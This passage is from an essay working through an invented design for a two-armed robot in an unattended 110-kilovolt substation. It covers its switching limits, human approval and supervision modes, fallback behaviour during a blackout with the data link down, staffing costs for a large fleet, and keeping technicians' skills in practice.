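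The three announced criteria were completing the task, adapting to the surroundings and generalising to new conditions. They did not include stopping on command or handing over control to a person, although a grid operator needs a robot to do both before letting it near a breaker.

### Trials in France, Thailand and California

Robots that only inspect have a longer record. The Swiss manufacturer ANYbotics describes a trial of its four-legged robot with RTE, the French transmission operator. Each 20-minute mission covered up to 35 inspection points, some in the dark or under spraying water. Staff could also drive the robot remotely to look at incidents. This is a vendor's account, but the mission length is useful for planning.

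In a pilot in Thailand described in Aridej and Laohanan (2026), *Experience from pilot implementation of substation inspection robots*, wheeled robots completed over 150 rounds at two high-voltage substations. They read gauges and breaker positions, and found a temperature imbalance on a 22-kilovolt switch that led to maintenance. People normally scan for heat there only every six months. However, fences around the transformers blocked the view of some gauges, and the robots misread or could not read equipment types missing from their training data. Trained staff still had to confirm what the thermal images showed.

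In California, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District spent 36 months testing the same model of robot as RTE. Its inspectors drive the robot between substations in a van, start it at each site, and do the detailed investigation themselves. The utility has decided to extend this approach to its more than 270 substations, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Robot-assisted substation inspection and other advanced applications*, a conference programme entry by the utility and the manufacturer. With a person on site, a stuck robot or an odd reading delays the work by only a few minutes, but the robot is not there when a fault develops at night. EPRI's *Substation Robot Analytics* therefore describes robots that "live" in the substation as the best arrangement. It also lists an open research question about which data utilities can collect confidently.

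In stations that convert alternating to direct current, nobody can enter the halls that hold the conversion equipment while it is running, so only robots can work there during operation. *Deployment considerations of autonomous robots in HVDC converter stations* (Adapa and Bellary, 2026) sets out requirements for robots in these halls and in outdoor yards, including electrical clearance, communication inside shielded halls, and fully predictable fail-safe behaviour.

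### The station and its switching rules

The station in this design is invented, as are its figures unless a source is named. The unattended 110-kilovolt substation has two transformers and eight outgoing lines, called feeders, whose breakers are in a row of indoor cabinets. The control centre is 40 kilometres away, and the nearest repair crew is 45 minutes away by road. One wheeled robot with two arms stays on site.

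Three people have authority over the robot. The operations manager sets its limits. A supervisor answers requests from this robot and others. The duty controller runs the regional grid and is the only person who may order switching.

Substations already have strict rules for people, and the robot works under the same ones:

- **Switching orders.** The controller issues a written sequence of steps, and the person on site reads it back before starting. In China a second person watches as the first carries it out.
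- **Interlocks.** A disconnector is a switch that leaves a visible gap but cannot interrupt a heavy current, so opening it under load draws an arc. An interlock blocks it until the breaker is open.
- **Permits to work.** Before anyone touches a circuit, staff disconnect it, lock it against reconnection, test that it is dead, connect it to earth and screen off live parts nearby. Only then does a crew receive a permit, and nobody may reconnect the circuit until the crew hands the permit back.

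A robot could get around the interlocks with its hands. The electrical button on a breaker cabinet works through the interlock circuit, but the mechanical release on the breaker and the key that overrides the interlocks do not, so the robot's rules forbid it to touch either one. Interlocks also check only the state of the switches. They allow a breaker to open even if that cuts off a hospital, so the controller's order is still necessary.

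### Limits and oversight for three tasks

| | Patrol | Reading a meter in a cabinet | Opening a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Surveyed paths, at most 1 m/s, no contact with equipment | Listed low-voltage cabinets, at most 40 newtons on the door, no reaching past the door frame | Eight feeder breakers, by the electrical button only, and only to open |
| Oversight mode | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-the-loop for the day's list of cabinets, then human-on-the-loop | Human-in-the-loop for each operation |
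| Checks | Distance to conductors from the site survey; permit register | Label and surveyed position agree; no crew at work in the cabinet | Valid switching order; label, position and displayed current match the control centre's data; nobody nearby |
| Escalation rule | To the supervisor if a reading is abnormal, or unreadable twice | To the supervisor if the door sticks twice or the label is wrong | To the controller on any mismatch |
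| Safe fallback state | Parked on a marked bay clear of the paths | Arm out, door closed, robot a metre back | Hand off the button, arm out, robot on a marked spot beside the cabinets |

Patrols need no approval because a wrong turn on a surveyed path does little harm, and the safety filter keeps the robot away from the conductors. The supervisor doesn't watch continuously. A photograph of every gauge stays on file, so a specialist can check a sample of the readings the robot classified as normal.

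The cabinet task falls between the other two. Taking the reading is harmless, but an open door exposes live terminals and lets in rain or animals. Each morning the supervisor spends about a minute approving a list of cabinets and can remove any that shouldn't be on it. If the robot cannot close a door, it asks for help at a higher priority than for an unreadable meter.

The controller can normally open a breaker remotely, so the robot is needed only when the remote command fails. The design never lets the robot close a breaker, because a wrong closing could put voltage on a line that someone is repairing. An unnecessary opening cuts off customers, which is harmful but usually reversible.

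After the robot presses the button, it and the control centre both check that the current has dropped to zero on all three phases, the circuit's separate conductors. A breaker can jam with one phase still connected, and its position indicator may not show that.

### A normal day

At 06:00 the robot's authorisation layer receives the day's rules. A crew holds a permit for feeder 3 from 09:00 to 12:00, so the map marks the area around that feeder's cabinet as closed to the robot for those hours. The supervisor approves a list of four meters.

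The station has 175 inspection points. At the pace of the French trial, the robot needs five 20-minute missions to cover them. It reads 172 points and fails twice at two gauges, one fogged and one of a type it was not trained on. The supervisor reads both from the photographs and flags the new type for the developer.

The last point is transformer 2, where the vibration is twice its usual level. Outside the fence, a road crew is breaking up asphalt, and the ground carries the vibration into the transformer's base. A rule that took a vibrating transformer out of service would have done so needlessly, even though the measurement was accurate. The supervisor sees that transformer 1 is vibrating too, which suggests an outside source, and finds the road crew on the gate camera. A repeat measurement during the crew's lunch break is normal. The manager then adds a rule requiring the robot to measure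 both transformers before raising this alarm.

At 10:30 the door of a meter cabinet sticks. The robot pulls twice at the permitted force, backs away and sends a request for help. A technician from the repair crew opens the door by hand and finds a bent hinge.

### A local fault

That afternoon the robot points its thermal camera through a window in the feeder 4 cabinet and finds a cable connection at 95°C, warming by 2°C a minute. The connection will be damaged at 125°C, so there are 15 minutes to act.

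| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:10 | The robot alerts the supervisor. |
| 14:11 | The supervisor compares last month's image and calls the controller. |
| 14:12 | The controller declares a local fault. The robot drops its patrol, drives to the cabinets and waits with its arms folded. |
| 14:13 | The controller connects the far end of feeder 4 to a neighbouring feeder, so its 900 customers will keep their supply. |
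| 14:15 | The controller's remote command to open the breaker fails. |
| 14:16 | The controller sends the robot a switching order, valid for ten minutes. |
| 14:17 | The robot opens the door of the control compartment and checks the label, position and current. |
| 14:19 | It presses the button, and the current drops to zero on all three phases. The connection has reached 113°C. |

The robot keeps people away from the cabinet when it is most dangerous, since a failing connection can produce an electric arc that causes severe burns. A crew arrives later to isolate, test and earth the circuit, then finish the job. The robot stays out of the area while their permit is open.

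The controller also needs a plan in case the door sticks. If the breaker is still closed at 14:22, the controller undoes the connection to the neighbouring feeder and remotely opens the breaker above all four feeders on that side. This cuts off 3,600 customers, but it doesn't depend on the robot. Without that deadline, the robot could use up the remaining minutes pulling at the handle.

If the data link had failed at 14:17, the order would normally have lapsed, because the controller might have changed the plan. For this fault, the controller can mark the order "complete if the link drops". The robot may then open this one breaker without the link until the order expires at 14:26, because a named person has decided that in advance.

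### A regional blackout with the data link down

At 16:00 every incoming line goes dead and the link to the control centre fails. Relays act within fractions of a second, without the robot. The design must specify what the robot may do over the next few hours, when nobody can reach it.

The design follows one rule: software may tighten the robot's limits by itself, but only a person may loosen them.

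| Signal | Who changes the mode | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A crew receives a permit | Controller | Stays out of the area |
| A fault alarm | Controller | Stops its patrol and waits near the fault |
| No signal from the control centre for 10 seconds | Conventional software at the station | Finishes any marked order, otherwise takes its arm out of the cabinet; starts no new contact with equipment |
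| No signal, and all incoming lines dead for one minute | Conventional software at the station | Makes one patrol, then parks |
| A crew arrives | Crew leader, with a key switch on site | Works only under the crew's direct control |
| Power and link return | Controller, after reading the record | Resumes patrols |

At 16:00 the robot is reading a meter. It withdraws its arm, closes the door and starts one 20-minute patrol of 35 points, where it mainly checks breaker positions, transformer oil levels and signs of fire. Then it parks by the gate and switches off the computer that runs its learned model.

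Battery power limits what the robot can do here. It can drive for 90 minutes on a full charge, and it cannot recharge because its dock has no power. The engineers kept the dock off the station battery, which powers the relays and breaker controls that the crew will need to restore the station.

The crew arrives at 17:15, delayed by dark traffic lights. The parked robot sends its pictures to their tablet over a short-range radio. Before entering, they know which breakers are open and that nothing is burning. They call the controller by satellite phone and operate the breakers by hand.

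A more autonomous robot might have started switching 75 minutes earlier. It could also have done damage, because controllers restore a dead grid in steps, matching each block of customers to the available generation. Some operators first open every breaker in a dead station so they can choose what to reconnect. The manager could let the robot do that under a standing order. The design instead gives the job to the station's conventional control system, because it can carry out the same sequence with less that can go wrong, and a crew would still have to close the breakers if the link stayed down.

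Parking also keeps requests from piling up. If 100 stations lose power together, their 100 parked robots send none. When the link returns, the controller brings the robots back in order of importance, starting with those at stations that supply hospitals.

### Three designs compared

Suppose a utility has 100 such stations and considers three arrangements. People could approve every action, only supervise, or combine the two as described above. The comparison uses these assumed numbers:

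- Each robot makes 175 inspection stops and four meter readings a day. The whole fleet opens one breaker a day.
- Approval takes 15 seconds for a stop, two minutes for a meter, one minute for a day's list of meters, and ten minutes for a breaker.
- In every design, 2% of stops need a person for two minutes, and one meter in ten needs a person for ten minutes.
- A supervisor is busy for 70% of an eight-hour shift, or 336 minutes.

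| | Approval for everything | Supervision only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per day | 105 hours | 18 hours | 20 hours |
| Supervisor shifts per day | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Time to open the feeder 4 breaker | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Customers cut off by opening it | 0 | 900, unless the supervisor intervenes | 0 |
| Approvals per day | About 17,900 | None | About 100 |
| Who answers for a wrong action | The supervisor who clicked | Disputed between the manager who set the limits and the supervisor who did not intervene | The manager for patrols, the supervisor for the meter list, the controller for breakers |

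In the first design, the robot also waits a minute for permission before driving, another before opening the door and another before pressing the button, so it reaches the button at 14:22, the controller's deadline. Responsibility looks clearest in this design because a named supervisor approves every action, but each supervisor would approve more than 900 actions per shift, almost all harmless, and approval would become routine, as it did for the engineer at the waterworks.

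Supervision alone is five minutes faster at the breaker because the robot doesn't wait for the controller. In this case the controller used those minutes to keep 900 customers supplied. If a connection would fail in six minutes, the faster design would be better.

The mixed design needs no more shifts than supervision alone because breaker operations are rare. Its weak point is the assumed share of exceptions. If fog or snow tripled that share, the work would rise to about 57 hours, or 11 shifts. The utility could postpone some patrols that day, but the same weather makes faults more likely.

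### Can thousands of robots depend on remote staff?

Liang would object that none of this works at scale. Remote stations rarely have anyone on site, and 林 reports Liang as arguing that people cannot back up hundreds or thousands of robots from a distance. A robot at such a station must, without help, inspect, recharge, get around obstacles, right itself after a fall and avoid touching live equipment. Liang concludes that near-human ability to handle problems is the industry's minimum requirement.

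On ordinary days, each robot in the mixed design takes about 12 minutes of a person's time, so one person's shift covers about 28 robots. State Grid's planned 8,500 robots would need about 306 shifts a day, or about 490 people once weekends and holidays are covered. Under the same assumptions as before, including an inspector's cost of 300,000 yuan a year, the staff would cost about 150 million yuan a year, compared with 5.8 billion for the robots themselves. If each robot needed two hours of help a day, the staffing cost would be ten times higher, and Liang would be right even in good weather.

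Liang's argument is much stronger in an emergency. If the 306 shifts are spread evenly over the day, 102 people are on duty at any time. If a typhoon caused all 8,500 robots to send a question at once, and each took five minutes to answer, those 102 people would need almost seven hours to answer them all. More staff would help little where the link is down, and a remote person cannot lift a robot that has fallen across an access road.

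So the robots do need the abilities on Liang's list. These all concern looking after the robot and moving safely, which the mixed design already lets it do without asking. A robot that can recharge, recover from a fall and park by itself does not burden remote staff during a blackout, even if it is not allowed to operate breakers.

Liang could answer that a robot which parks when it loses contact is least useful when the station most needs it. This is a real drawback, since customers in the blackout example may wait up to 75 minutes longer for the first switching. Whether to accept that delay depends on evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as thousands of correct switching operations on real equipment, including some with damaged doors and wrong labels. Many teams in one contest failed at doors, which is a reason to wait. A utility could start by letting the robot open one breaker on one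 feeder under a standing order, at a station where a mistake would affect few people.

### Staff who can work without the robots

The mixed design also depends on the crew that arrives at 17:15, who must find their way around a dark station, judge whether equipment is safe and operate breakers by hand. These skills fade when robots take over the routine work. At the Huangpu replacement rate, technicians would keep less than a fifth of their inspection practice.

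RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to develop a way to monitor weaknesses that can build up gradually and stay hidden until a disruption. These include the loss of workforce skills, dependence on a few suppliers, and failures that spread between connected systems. The project uses detailed evidence from energy and water. It is still under way, so it does not yet show how quickly workforce skills fade or how much the loss matters.

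Its framework separates how far an organisation relies on AI, where the resulting weaknesses come from, and how mature its safeguards are. The three dimensions fit the invented utility easily:

| Dimension | What the utility can measure |
|---|---|
| Exposure to AI | Share of patrols and switching that only robots do |
| Sources of weakness | Number of robots that use the same model, supplier or data link |
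| Maturity of safeguards | Time a crew needs to restore a station without robots |

The second row matters for State Grid, which plans to favor robots that are compatible with its in-house AI model and can run it locally. Running the model on site lets a robot keep working when the link fails, but stations that use the same model are exposed to the same errors.

Keeping technicians in practice costs less than the robots save. If 50 technicians serve the 100 stations, and each makes one three-hour patrol a month without the robot and spends two days a year practising switching in a training bay, the total is 2,600 hours a year, or about 1.4 full-time posts. The training bay is disconnected from the grid, so practising there doesn't bring back the danger the robots were bought to remove.

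The third row needs an exercise in which the utility switches off the robot and the data link at one station, without warning the crew or disconnecting customers, and times how long the crew takes to report every breaker position and be ready to switch. The utility can run this exercise once a year. If a crew that once needed 40 minutes now needs 70, the utility should have its technicians do more of the patrols before it gives the robots more authority.
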